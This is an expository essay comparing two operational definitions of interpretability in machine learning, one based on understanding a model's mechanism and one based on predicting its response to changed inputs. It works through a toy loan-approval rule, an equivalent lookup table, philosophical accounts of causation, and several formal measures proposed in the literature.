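# Two operational definitions of interpretability: understanding how a model decides and knowing how its output responds to changed inputs

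## The two definitions and the tests they imply

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or what it does. It is in demand in fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice, where a model may predict well on average and still reach some of its decisions for unacceptable reasons. Researchers agree more on the need for interpretability than on what the word means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found many papers that described their models as interpretable without further explanation, and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) were still sorting through differing definitions.

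Two definitions of interpretability recur. Under the understanding definition, a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can accurately understand how it reaches its decisions. Under the response definition, it is interpretable to the degree that a person can say how its output changes when its input changes. Either could serve as an operational definition, meaning one that states how to test whether, or how far, something is present. Under the first definition, an examiner has to find out what a person believes about the model's workings and whether those beliefs are true. Under the second, the examiner changes an input and compares the new output with a prediction made beforehand.

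### Trained models and why people struggle to follow them

Programmers write the rules that determine a traditional program's output, but in machine learning they specify only how the program learns. In supervised learning, the dominant kind, the program receives examples with the correct answers attached. These might be images of skin marks, each labelled cancerous or harmless. The program adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the answers. The result is a trained model, a function that takes an input and returns an output. The literature often calls any such output a "decision", even when it is only a label on a picture.

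A linear model is easy to interpret because each input variable has a weight, and changing the variable changes the output at a constant rate. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) describes how this simplicity disappears as designers add input variables and use more complex functions, because the effect of changing one input comes to depend on the values of the others.

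Deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple connected units, add a further difficulty. Beisbart and Räz point out that even scientists who know every parameter of a network may still not understand it, because they cannot easily map the activity of its units to features that people recognise in the data. The computation is also very long, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a method opaque when it has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. A model's mechanism is the series of internal steps by which it computes its output from its input. A circuit is a part of a neural network to which researchers ascribe a particular behaviour.

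### Understanding definitions

The wording that later writers repeat most comes from Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research in philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to one another. Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a ...", and credits the definition to a survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton from the same year. Biran and Cotton themselves, as Beisbart and Räz quote them, call a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", whether by introspection or through an explanation that the system produces. Someone could understand the cause of one decision while knowing little about the system's operations.

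The wording changed again in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, where the chapter *Interpretability* gives Miller's definition with "a human" in place of "an observer". This narrows the definition, because an observer might be another computer program.

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapt a dictionary definition to define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive and propose experiments as a way towards an operational one. None of these definitions explicitly requires accuracy, but all of them should, because a person with a clear but false account of a model has not understood it.

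The gap between the two definitions depends partly on what a cause is. On the counterfactual account that Miller reviews, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Knowing the cause of a decision therefore means knowing something, though perhaps very little, about how the output would have differed. Miller describes an imaginary system that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Most people would accept that answer, but it does not tell them what label the system would return if someone painted out two of the legs. The animal would still have eight eyes and no wings, a combination that matches no six-legged animal in Miller's table. Miller's survey suggests that such partial explanations are normal, since people rarely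 expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes selected from many.

### Response definitions

The response wording goes back at least to December 2018, when *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability* (Gall, 2018), an article for a trade website, described interpretability as the extent to which one is "able to predict what is going to happen, given a change in input" or in the algorithm's parameters. Gall reserved the word "explainability" for an account of the internal mechanics in human terms. The article compares this distinction to a school science experiment, where a pupil can see what is happening but needs the chemistry to explain it. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) repeats the definition in an academic setting, but it refers to prediction for "specific inputs or parameters" and no longer mentions a change.

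An earlier version of the definition based on changed inputs used the word "explainable" instead of "interpretable". *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017), a research agenda for the computer systems that run AI, calls a decision explainable if one can identify the properties of the input responsible for it and answer "what-if" questions. For an X-ray, that means knowing which features of an organ led to the diagnosis and how the diagnosis would change if those features were slightly different. The same passage says that "interpretable" typically means an expert can understand the output in the terms of the field. The agenda also suggests recording the computation and replaying it on altered inputs, for instance by masking regions of a security video to find out what set off a false alarm.

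In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a large survey usually cited by its 2020 journal date, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write that a practical interpretation should provide one of three things: an understanding of the model's mechanisms and predictions, a visualization of its rules, or "hints on what could perturb the model". Knowing how a model responds to changed inputs is therefore one of several acceptable options, but a hint about what could perturb the model gives much less information than a prediction of what it will do. The survey defines interpretability itself as explaining, or providing meaning, in terms a human can understand.

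This approach uses several terms. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's input, small or large. Sensitivity is how much the output changes under a given perturbation (statisticians also use the word for the true positive rate, which is unrelated). A counterfactual input is a changed version of an actual input, such as the spider with two legs painted out, used to find out what the model would have done. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output.

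A person testing a network may not think to try the input changes that matter. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) discusses adversarial examples, which are images that people cannot tell apart from correctly classified ones but that a network misclassifies. The network's reported confidence in the wrong answer can easily exceed 99%. A test that used only visible changes would miss these images.

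### Predicting the model's result

A definition that falls between these two describes interpretability as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Molnar's chapter and others credit it to *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) reports the same idea as a user's ability to predict the results "correctly and efficiently". Efficiency is worth keeping in the definition because anyone with the parameters and enough time could reproduce any output by doing the arithmetic.

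This ability is generally called simulatability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, either on new inputs or on changed versions of a known input. Lipton uses the word more strictly, calling a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Simulatability can serve either definition because a person who steps through the calculations has followed the mechanism, while one who merely predicts well may have learned patterns in the model's outputs from examples.

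There is a philosophical case for treating good prediction as a sign of understanding. Beisbart and Räz note that for some authors, including Henk de Regt, understanding consists partly of abilities, such as anticipating what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. If so, a person who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs at least some of the time, and persistent failure is evidence that they don't understand it. Success is weaker evidence that they do, because a person can also predict outputs correctly without understanding the model.

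Di Castro and Bertini (2019) adopt both the Miller and Kim definitions in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*. They treat a model as a black box and train a decision tree, a branching series of threshold questions, to reproduce its outputs. One of their black boxes was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking up the most similar stored cases. On a credit-risk dataset, a tree with 111 nodes agreed with this classifier on 94% of the samples, and a tree with 353 nodes agreed on 100%. Somebody who mastered the larger tree could predict the classifier's output on every one of those samples. But they would misunderstand how the classifier works if they took the tree for its mechanism, because a nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't use threshold questions.

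### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton's main distinction, between transparency and post-hoc explanation, does not correspond to the definitions so far. Transparency concerns how the model works. It can hold for the whole model (simulatability, in the strict sense), for its parts (each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning), or for the training procedure (for a linear model, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution). Post-hoc explanation, which people produce after training, concerns what else users can learn from the model. It includes explanations in words, visualizations, and lists of similar cases. Lipton does not regard the division as absolute.

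Therefore, no family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with enough variables is too large for anyone to simulate, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. Even a weight that is easy to read can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

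Many post-hoc explanations give only limited knowledge of how a model's output responds to changed inputs. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image where a change would most influence the output, but it holds only near that image. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Lipton also describes a system by Krening and colleagues that explains its actions in words. One model chooses the actions, and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, supplies the commentary. The commentary may sound plausible but fail to describe why the first model acted. How closely an explanation matches what the model actually did is called faithfulness, and it corresponds to the word "accurately" in the understanding definition, which applies to a person's understanding.

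### Robustness and causality as separate properties

Doshi-Velez and Kim would not accept the response definition as a definition of interpretability. They list robustness and causality, along with fairness and privacy, as other properties people want from a model. They define robustness as whether an algorithm maintains a certain level of performance when its inputs or parameters vary. Causality means that the predicted change in output under a perturbation "will occur in the real system". They see interpretability as a way to check such properties when nobody has formalised them.

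Their condition on causality is stronger than anything in the response definition, which concerns only the model. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, because asthmatic patients in the training data had received more aggressive treatment. Someone could correctly say that adding asthma lowers the predicted risk and still be badly wrong about patients. A hospital that used the model for triage would withhold the treatment that had kept the risk low. The understanding definition doesn't rule out this mistake either, since a person can follow every step of the calculation without knowing how doctors treated the people in the data. But someone with either kind of knowledge can show the odd association to a doctor, who may see what is wrong with it.

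### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of tests for claims of interpretability. In the most demanding, real experts do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the model's explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors or learn new facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using as a baseline how much explanations written by people help with the same task. Success is strong evidence that the model's explanations are useful for that task, but only indirect evidence that the experts understand how the model decides, since they might do better for other reasons.

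The middle level keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three designs:

- In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what change to the input would produce a different, specified output. In a common variant, the experimenter makes the change and the participant predicts the result.

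Forced choice measures which explanations people find convincing, so it cannot detect an unfaithful explanation that reads well. Counterfactual simulation tests the response definition almost directly. None of the three tests measures understanding as directly, and experimenters usually have to infer it from people's predictions.

The least demanding level of evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of variables in a model, and optimises it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the class of models is interpretable. Without such experiments, the proxy rests on the researcher's hunch. They also say that, at all three levels, the kind of evaluation should match the claim.

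### What it means to certify a property

All these tests check only a sample of cases. Certifying a property means establishing it for every case in a stated range, including those nobody tried. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that a complete test is almost never possible for complex tasks, because running through all possible inputs may be infeasible. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible combinations, which a computer can check one by one. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible versions, roughly 10<sup>236</sup>, which is too many for any computer to check.

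The alternative is to prove how the output responds to changed inputs, which is easy for simple models. If a linear model gives a variable the weight *w*, raising that variable by *d* changes the output by exactly *wd*, whatever the starting values of the inputs. An experiment in which participants predict 90% of outputs correctly supports only an estimate, and only for inputs like those in the experiment.

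The stated range matters as much as the proof. Scorzato recalls that Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found that they do not always hold. Some recent definitions therefore specify the range. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an attribution to predict an intervention's effect in advance, within a set tolerance, for a named family of interventions. It also requires the attributed variables to be part of the computation that produces the output.

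## One small model judged by both definitions

Suppose a lender's program approves anyone with an income of at least €30,000 or savings of at least €20,000, and refuses everyone else. It approves an applicant with an income of €40,000 and savings of €25,000. Someone who has read the rule can explain that the applicant met both thresholds and that either would have been enough. They can also say what the program would do with any other pair of figures. For a program this small, knowing the full rule is enough to satisfy both definitions.

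The two definitions give different results when a person knows less about the model. An examiner who cannot read the rule might instead submit altered copies of the application, changing one figure at a time. Cutting the income to zero doesn't change the decision, because the savings are still above 20, and cutting the savings to zero doesn't change it either, because the income is still above 30. The decision therefore has zero sensitivity to each figure alone, however large the change. Only changing both figures, to an income below 30 and savings below 20, produces a refusal.

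The table compares this program with two others, one that requires both figures to reach their thresholds and one that approves everybody.

| Income | Savings | Either figure is enough | Both figures are necessary | Everyone passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | approve | approve | approve |
| 0 | 25 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 40 | 0 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | approve |

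An examiner who changes one figure at a time sees only the first three rows, where the lender's program and the one that approves everybody give the same answers. This examiner could correctly predict the result of every such change and still believe the lender's program ignores both figures.

The fourth row corrects the mistake, but larger programs have many more combinations to try. Suppose a program accepts any one of 20 sufficient reasons and an applicant has all of them. There are 1,048,575 ways to remove one or more of the reasons, and only removing all 20 leads to a refusal. An examiner might well try removing all 20 first, but the refusal would not show which of them had mattered. Researchers have proved more general limits on what feature attributions can reveal about a model's responses.

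### Which figure caused the approval

Miller's definition requires a person to understand the cause of a decision, so it matters whether the income, the savings or both caused this one. Neither figure is a cause under the counterfactual account that Miller reviews, known in law as the "but-for" test, because the program would have approved the loan on the other alone. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined, because several sufficient causes are present together. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination and also in cases of preemption, which the paper distinguishes from them. In preemption, either of two routes could have produced the outcome, but one operates and stops the other.

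Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, relax the test. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if it meets three conditions:

- Both events happened.
- The other variables have some setting, possibly an imaginary one, under which changing the first event would prevent the second. While the first event stays as it was, this setting must not prevent the second by itself.
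- The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

In their example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it all down. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so that match is a cause. The loan has the same structure. With the savings set to zero, the program approves an applicant with an income of 40 and refuses one with an income of 10, so the income is a cause of the approval. By the same argument, the savings are also a cause.

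*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows only settings in which the other variables keep their actual values. The savings must then stay at 25, so lowering the income alone doesn't change the decision. Under this version, the two figures together are the cause, and each is only part of a cause. If the lender required both figures to reach their thresholds, each would be a cause by itself under either version. Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the newer version treats the two lending rules differently.

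Which figure caused the approval can also depend on the program's inner workings. Many programming languages evaluate a condition such as "income at least 30 or savings at least 20" from left to right and stop as soon as one part is true. A program written that way would never check this applicant's savings. Halpern analyses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. When the model includes a variable for whether the match started the fire without lightning, the lightning is the only cause of the fire, and the match is not even part of a cause. By the same reasoning, the income is the only cause of the approval. If the programmer had put the savings first, the savings would be the only cause. The two programs return the same decision for every possible applicant, so changing only the inputs could not show an examiner which figure caused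 this approval.

Beckers (2021) argues in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that testing definitions of causation against problem cases has not produced a consensus. Beckers starts from the intuition that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect, derives twelve new definitions and recommends one. On the simplest reading of that intuition, both of the applicant's figures are causes, since each is sufficient by itself. Because philosophers have not settled on one definition, "the cause of a decision" is too imprecise to define what a person has to know about this loan. But someone who knows the rule, the two figures and the order of the checks has the facts that all these definitions apply to.

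### The same outputs from a lookup table

Suppose next that both figures are whole numbers of thousands from 0 to 999. An engineer runs the rule on all 1,000,000 pairs, stores the answers in a table, and deploys the table in place of the rule. The 600 pairs with an income below 30 and savings below 20 are marked "refuse", and the other 999,400 are marked "approve". For each application, the new program looks up the entry for its pair of figures and returns it, without comparing either figure with a threshold.

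Every response test gives the same result on the table as on the original program, regardless of whether it changes one figure or both, or by how much. Someone who believes the deployed program compares the income with 30 will predict all its outputs correctly but be wrong about how it produces them.

Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses a much larger table to make a similar argument about minds. Block imagines programmers who list every series of sentences that a person could type in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the series that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and returns its next sentence. The list is enormous but finite, and the machine would reply sensibly to anything. Block nevertheless concludes that it has "the intelligence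 of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. Two systems could therefore behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in whether they are intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that Block's machine shows its lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. That dispute is about intelligence, whereas the lender example relies only on the less contentious premise that different procedures can produce the same outputs. Anyone can check that premise on a table of a million entries.

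Block thinks some internal differences don't matter. If Martians behaved as people do but processed information differently, Block says, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Similarly, the difference between the rule and the table matters more to some people than to others. Telling the applicant that the stored entry for 40 and 25 was "approve" is accurate but explains almost nothing. The rule that the engineer used to fill in the table is a better answer. But an engineer who has to edit the program needs to know that it is a table.

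### A rule for a distant case

Another version of the program keeps the original rule and adds a line that refuses anyone from one particular postcode with an income above 200. The applicant lives elsewhere. Any test near this applicant gives the same result as before, because an examiner would have to change the postcode to that one and raise the income fivefold to trigger the new line.

Random testing is not much better. Suppose that the test applications are spread evenly over 1,000 postcodes, and that 1% of those in each postcode have an income above 200. The extra rule then applies to one random application in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Anyone who reads the code will see the rule immediately, but a neural network that had learned the same exception would have no line of code that states it.

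The examiner who missed the rule may still understand this applicant's approval well enough, because the exception did not apply. But it would be a mistake to generalise from tests around one applicant to the whole program.

### When the published rule and the deployed program differ

Reading a rule also has a weakness, because the published rule may not be the one in use. If the lender publishes "an income of at least 30" but a programmer types "more than 30", a reader may understand the published rule perfectly but misunderstand the deployed program. The two versions give different decisions only when the income is exactly 30 and the savings are below 20, which is true of 20 of the million pairs.

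The reader could not detect the error from the published rule alone. If the lender keeps its code private, the reader can find the error only by predicting outputs and comparing them with what the program returns. The application with an income of 40 and savings of 25 would not reveal it, but one with an income of 30 and savings of 5 would. So although the understanding definition concerns how a model works, a person may need response tests to check whether their understanding is accurate.

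### The argument that the two definitions are one

Some philosophers would deny that there are two things to define. On James Woodward's interventionist account, explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on and how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation contains a true generalisation relating causes to the outcome, and the actual values of those causes. A person must be able to derive from these both the actual outcome and how it would have changed under other values, which answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The generalisation need not hold everywhere. Under Hooke's law, for example, a spring's force is proportional to its extension, but the law fails if someone stretches the spring too far.

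White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, apply Woodward's account to machine learning. They treat the input features as the causes of a prediction, so explaining a prediction means knowing how it depends on those features. The lender's rule counts as an explanation because it correctly implies approval for figures of 40 and 25 and refusal for 10 and 10. If Woodward's account is right, someone who knows how the output responds to every change of input has a causal explanation of each decision. Fully meeting the response definition would then also meet the understanding definition.

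This argument requires far more than a few correct predictions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed that a refused applicant could receive a statement such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." White and d'Avila Garcez object that such statements explain little by themselves. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him at $35,000. The bank's program might ignore any raise that leaves his salary below $35,000, or it might also accept $34,000 if he enrolled on an MBA. A statement about the original lending rule can be incomplete in the same way. A refused applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 10 might learn that an income of 30 would have been enough, but not that savings of 20 would have been enough too.

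White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want an equation that is at least approximately true near the case being explained, along with examples of changed inputs. Their method, CLEAR, fits such an equation to a model's outputs and reports its errors. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. When they changed the person's record to "married", the probability rose to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. They acknowledge that an accurate equation may be too complex for non-technical users, and suggest giving different users different levels of detail. But a bank customer given such an equation could work out how any change to the inputs would affect a decision and still not understand the decision.

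The lookup table is a more serious difficulty for the argument. The rule and the table produce the same output for every changed input, so if explaining those outputs were enough, a single explanation would be complete for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers who study mechanisms commonly reject that conclusion and hold that a correct relation between input and output doesn't describe a mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug leads to recovery without showing how the drug works. These philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs, and some of their critics argue that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

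### Changing the program's inner parts

A defender of the single definition can answer that Woodward's questions also apply to the parts inside a program. In the original program, raising the income threshold from 30 to 35 changes the decision for 100 pairs of figures, those with an income from 30 to 34 and savings below 20. In the table, changing one stored entry changes the decision for one pair. An examiner who edits the inner parts can therefore tell the program from the table. On this view, knowing a mechanism means knowing how the output responds to changes anywhere in the model.

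Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the corresponding argument about language models. When researchers say that a circuit computes a function, they are making a claim about causes inside the model, so they need evidence from interventions there. Their example is a model that refuses some requests. If the activity in one layer predicts the refusals, researchers cannot conclude that the layer produces them, because an earlier layer might influence both that activity and the refusals. If researchers replace the activity and the model then refuses more often, they have shown that the layer affects refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that it is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect would hold against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

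Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can do it by looking at, weighing or handling them, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, changing the input cannot distinguish the lender's rule from the table, but changing an inner part can. Even tests on inner parts may leave several possible explanations, and researchers have found competing explanations of a single small network that all pass such tests.

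This reply works only if the response definition is widened to include changes inside the model. Gall's version already included them, since it covered changes to an algorithm's parameters as well as its input. But someone could fully satisfy a definition limited to input changes without knowing whether the lender uses a rule or a table.

### Whether either demand is reasonable

Scorzato objects that the understanding definition is too strict if it requires a person to grasp every internal step. Most of the best scientific theories would fail it, because scientists use computers to derive results from them through millions of operations that no expert could reproduce by hand. According to Scorzato, scientists still understand these theories because a few equations determine all the operations. Those equations and the model's other assumptions cause its predictions, so a person who knows them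 does not need to follow each step.

The objection depends on knowing which details can be ignored. A scientist who runs a simulation knows that the exact random numbers it uses do not matter. Researchers have found no comparably simple rules for what to ignore in deep neural networks, so Scorzato counts a network's full specification, including its initial parameters and training data, among the network's assumptions. Scorzato calls demanding the whole mechanism "an act of desperation" when nobody knows which details matter, and unreasonable when people do know.

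The lookup table shows how far this view differs from a definition based on mechanism. Scorzato counts as causes only what is necessary to reproduce the outputs. By that standard, the one-line lending rule would be a complete account of the table, even though the table never compares an income with 30.

Knowing all of a model's responses may be just as hard. Scorzato notes in a footnote that predicting how the output would change under any change of input may require unlimited computing power, for most modern scientific models as much as for neural networks. Even a simple lending program could have too many inputs to check, since ten figures from 0 to 999 give 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Someone who knew a short rule for all ten figures would not need to check every combination, so knowing the mechanism can be the only practical way to know all the responses.

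Scorzato also asks what tools a person may use to predict a model's results. If any tool is allowed, a second copy of the same network will predict every output correctly, so all networks count as interpretable. But most of modern science becomes uninterpretable if no tools are allowed, because scientists need computers to derive its predictions. Scorzato suggests that Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in image recognition because the natural tool there is human eyesight. But a loan officer with a copy of the lender's program could answer any question about a changed application by running the copy, without reading its code.

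## Attempts to write the definition as a formula or a checklist

Verbal definitions don't specify who has to understand a model or how well. Since 2017, researchers have tried to specify this with formulas and checklists. The lender's rule and the lookup table are a good test of these proposals because the two programs return the same decision for every applicant but reach it differently. Any measure based only on outputs must give them the same score.

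### Interpretability as a gain in performance

The first formal, quantifiable definition apparently came from Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. That is the view taken in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), which argues that a system is interpretable only to a particular agent or for a particular task. Dhurandhar and colleagues begin with a "target model", which can be a person or a simple program, and measure its error on some task. A procedure then gives the target some information, and they measure the error again. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

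*e*<sub>after</sub> ≤ δ · *e*<sub>before</sub>

A smaller δ means a more interpretable procedure. The target must also be able to use the information. For instance, a linear model can use new variables or weights, but not information about how pairs of variables interact.

In one of their cases, they showed an engineer at a semiconductor factory a list of at most four rules learned from production data. The engineer used it to find and fix a problem with gas flows, and the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20% to 19%, a δ of 0.95. In another case, the target was a linear model that predicted patients' medical costs. Adding 19 variables selected from a more complex model cut its average error from 103.64% of mean spending to 95.83%, a δ of about 0.925.

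Suppose a loan officer predicts the lender's decisions and gets 20 out of 100 wrong. If the officer then reads the rule and makes no mistakes, δ is zero. The lookup table gives the same result, because the officer could look up each entry, or an engineer could work out the rule from the table and pass it on. So on this task the formula fits the response definition and does not distinguish the two programs.

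On other tasks it may not measure knowledge of the model. If the officer has to predict which applicants will repay, the same rule could score badly just because the lender chose poor thresholds. Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow the information to come from an "oracle" that uses no complex model. A coworker's lucky guess about the gas flows would have received the same δ as the list of rules. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that without the link to a task, anything could count as an explanation of anything else.

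Dhurandhar and colleagues add a condition for robustness. A target usually makes more errors on altered inputs than on ordinary ones, and the new information must reduce that gap to at most γ times its former size. This condition wouldn't detect that an officer doesn't know about the lender's special rule for one postcode, because they assume that the altered cases are at least moderately probable, and the rule applies to only one random application in 100,000.

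One of their own examples is far from any ordinary meaning of interpretability, because it doesn't require anyone to understand anything. The target is a neural network, and the procedure is a training technique that protects it against adversarial examples. The network became more robust (γ = 0.8) but less accurate (δ = 1.27).

### Agreement between a person and a model

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, treat a person and a model as two systems that process information. On a given input *x*, system A understands system B if their outputs nearly agree:

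dist(*f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*), *f*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)) < δ

*u*, the share of inputs for which this holds, measures how well A understands B overall. An applicant who knows only the published rule disagrees with the mistyped program on 20 of the million pairs of figures, so *u* is 0.99998. If the lender had made a table from that program, *u* would be the same.

What this definition measures depends on what counts as the person's output. If the output is a prediction of what the model will do, the formula measures simulatability. But Pan and Zhang mostly discuss image recognition, where the person's output is a judgement about the image. A loan officer who thinks the lender is too generous might refuse someone with an income of 31 and no savings, while knowing exactly why the program approves. Pan and Zhang argue that two systems with different outputs cannot understand each other, but this officer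 understands the program's decision while disagreeing with it.

The stricter version applies when an examiner can also observe intermediate results, and it requires each result inside the model to nearly match a result in the person's own reasoning, in the same order. The person may take extra steps, so someone who checks both of the applicant's figures still understands a program that stops after checking the income. The table might turn an income of 40 and savings of 25 into position 40,025 and return the entry stored there. A person who compares the figures with thresholds has no step that matches that position. The stricter version can therefore separate the rule from the table, which brings it much closer to the understanding definition. If the examiner can see only the table's input and output, however, it reduces to the looser version.

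Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can apply the stricter version to a whole human thought process. A person may recognise a handwritten "4" from two strokes, from a vertical line and a cross, or by intuition without noticing any parts, and there may be infinitely many other ways. Pan and Zhang therefore train a network one layer at a time. They show a user how each unit responds to sample images, ask whether the response matches a meaningful concept, and keep the units that the user accepts. This is a much weaker test, because a user may see a meaning in a unit that responds to something else.

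### Accuracy, relevance and length

A checklist can include qualities that are hard to put in a formula. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define their subject as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They propose judging an interpretation by three qualities:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data.
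- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

Distinguishing the two kinds of accuracy is useful because a person can describe a bad model perfectly. Even if the lender's thresholds predict repayment poorly, the one-line rule describes the program's decisions exactly. It also describes the table's decisions exactly, though it would probably be less relevant to an engineer who has to edit the table than to an applicant. Murdoch and colleagues offer no formula for descriptive accuracy or relevancy, so two examiners could score the same interpretation differently.

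They also require stability, meaning that nobody should interpret a part of a model that changes greatly when the model is retrained on slightly different data. This test differs from changing a model's input. A lending program could respond predictably to every new application but have thresholds that would move if the lender retrained it without a few old applications.

Their checklist allows for a conflict, since complex models often predict better than simple ones but are harder to describe accurately. Many researchers measure simplicity by counting a model's parts. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count the non-zero coefficients of linear models and the nodes of decision trees, and compare models only within the same family. By this count, the lender's rule is much simpler than a tree of yes-or-no questions with a separate outcome for each of the million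 pairs. As a decision tree, the rule has five nodes (two questions and three outcomes), while the larger tree has 1,999,999.

Counting operations gives a different result, because the lookup table needs only a few operations to find an entry, about as many as the rule. A user study in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) did find that people took longer and made more mistakes when a model performed more operations.

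The result also depends on what "length" means. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares interpretability to description length and cites Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The table takes up far more space than the rule, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low too, because a short program can generate it by applying the rule to every pair of figures. The paper's own definition combines both recurring ideas, since it covers understanding a model's inner workings and roughly characterising how its outputs relate to its inputs.

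### Definitions based on symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that four symmetries are enough to define an interpretable model. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same; rotating a circle, for example, doesn't change its shape.

They call the most basic symmetry inference equivariance. One can run the lender's program on an application and translate its output into words, or translate the application into terms the person uses and let the person work out the answer. The model has this symmetry if both routes give the same answer for every possible input. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, made this symmetry the whole definition of interpretability. The 2026 paper calls the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not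 enough)", partly because someone who can predict them may still not understand the model's internal behaviour.

The other symmetries are meant to fill that gap and to make the check practical. Information invariance means that a model can discard details of the input without losing anything relevant to the output. The lender's decision depends only on whether an applicant's income reaches 30 and whether their savings reach 20. An examiner who knows this can check four cases instead of a million. Concept-closure invariance means that the model and the person apply a word to the same things. An applicant who takes "income" to mean pay after tax will make wrong predictions if the lender means pay before tax.

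Structural invariance means that the model belongs to a class that the person can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums, and a model that answers yes when exactly one of two conditions is true. No weighted sum reproduces that pattern, so the student can't interpret the model. A researcher who can reason with bent lines as well as straight ones can. The student could reason about the lender's rule by giving one point for each threshold reached and approving anyone with at least one point.

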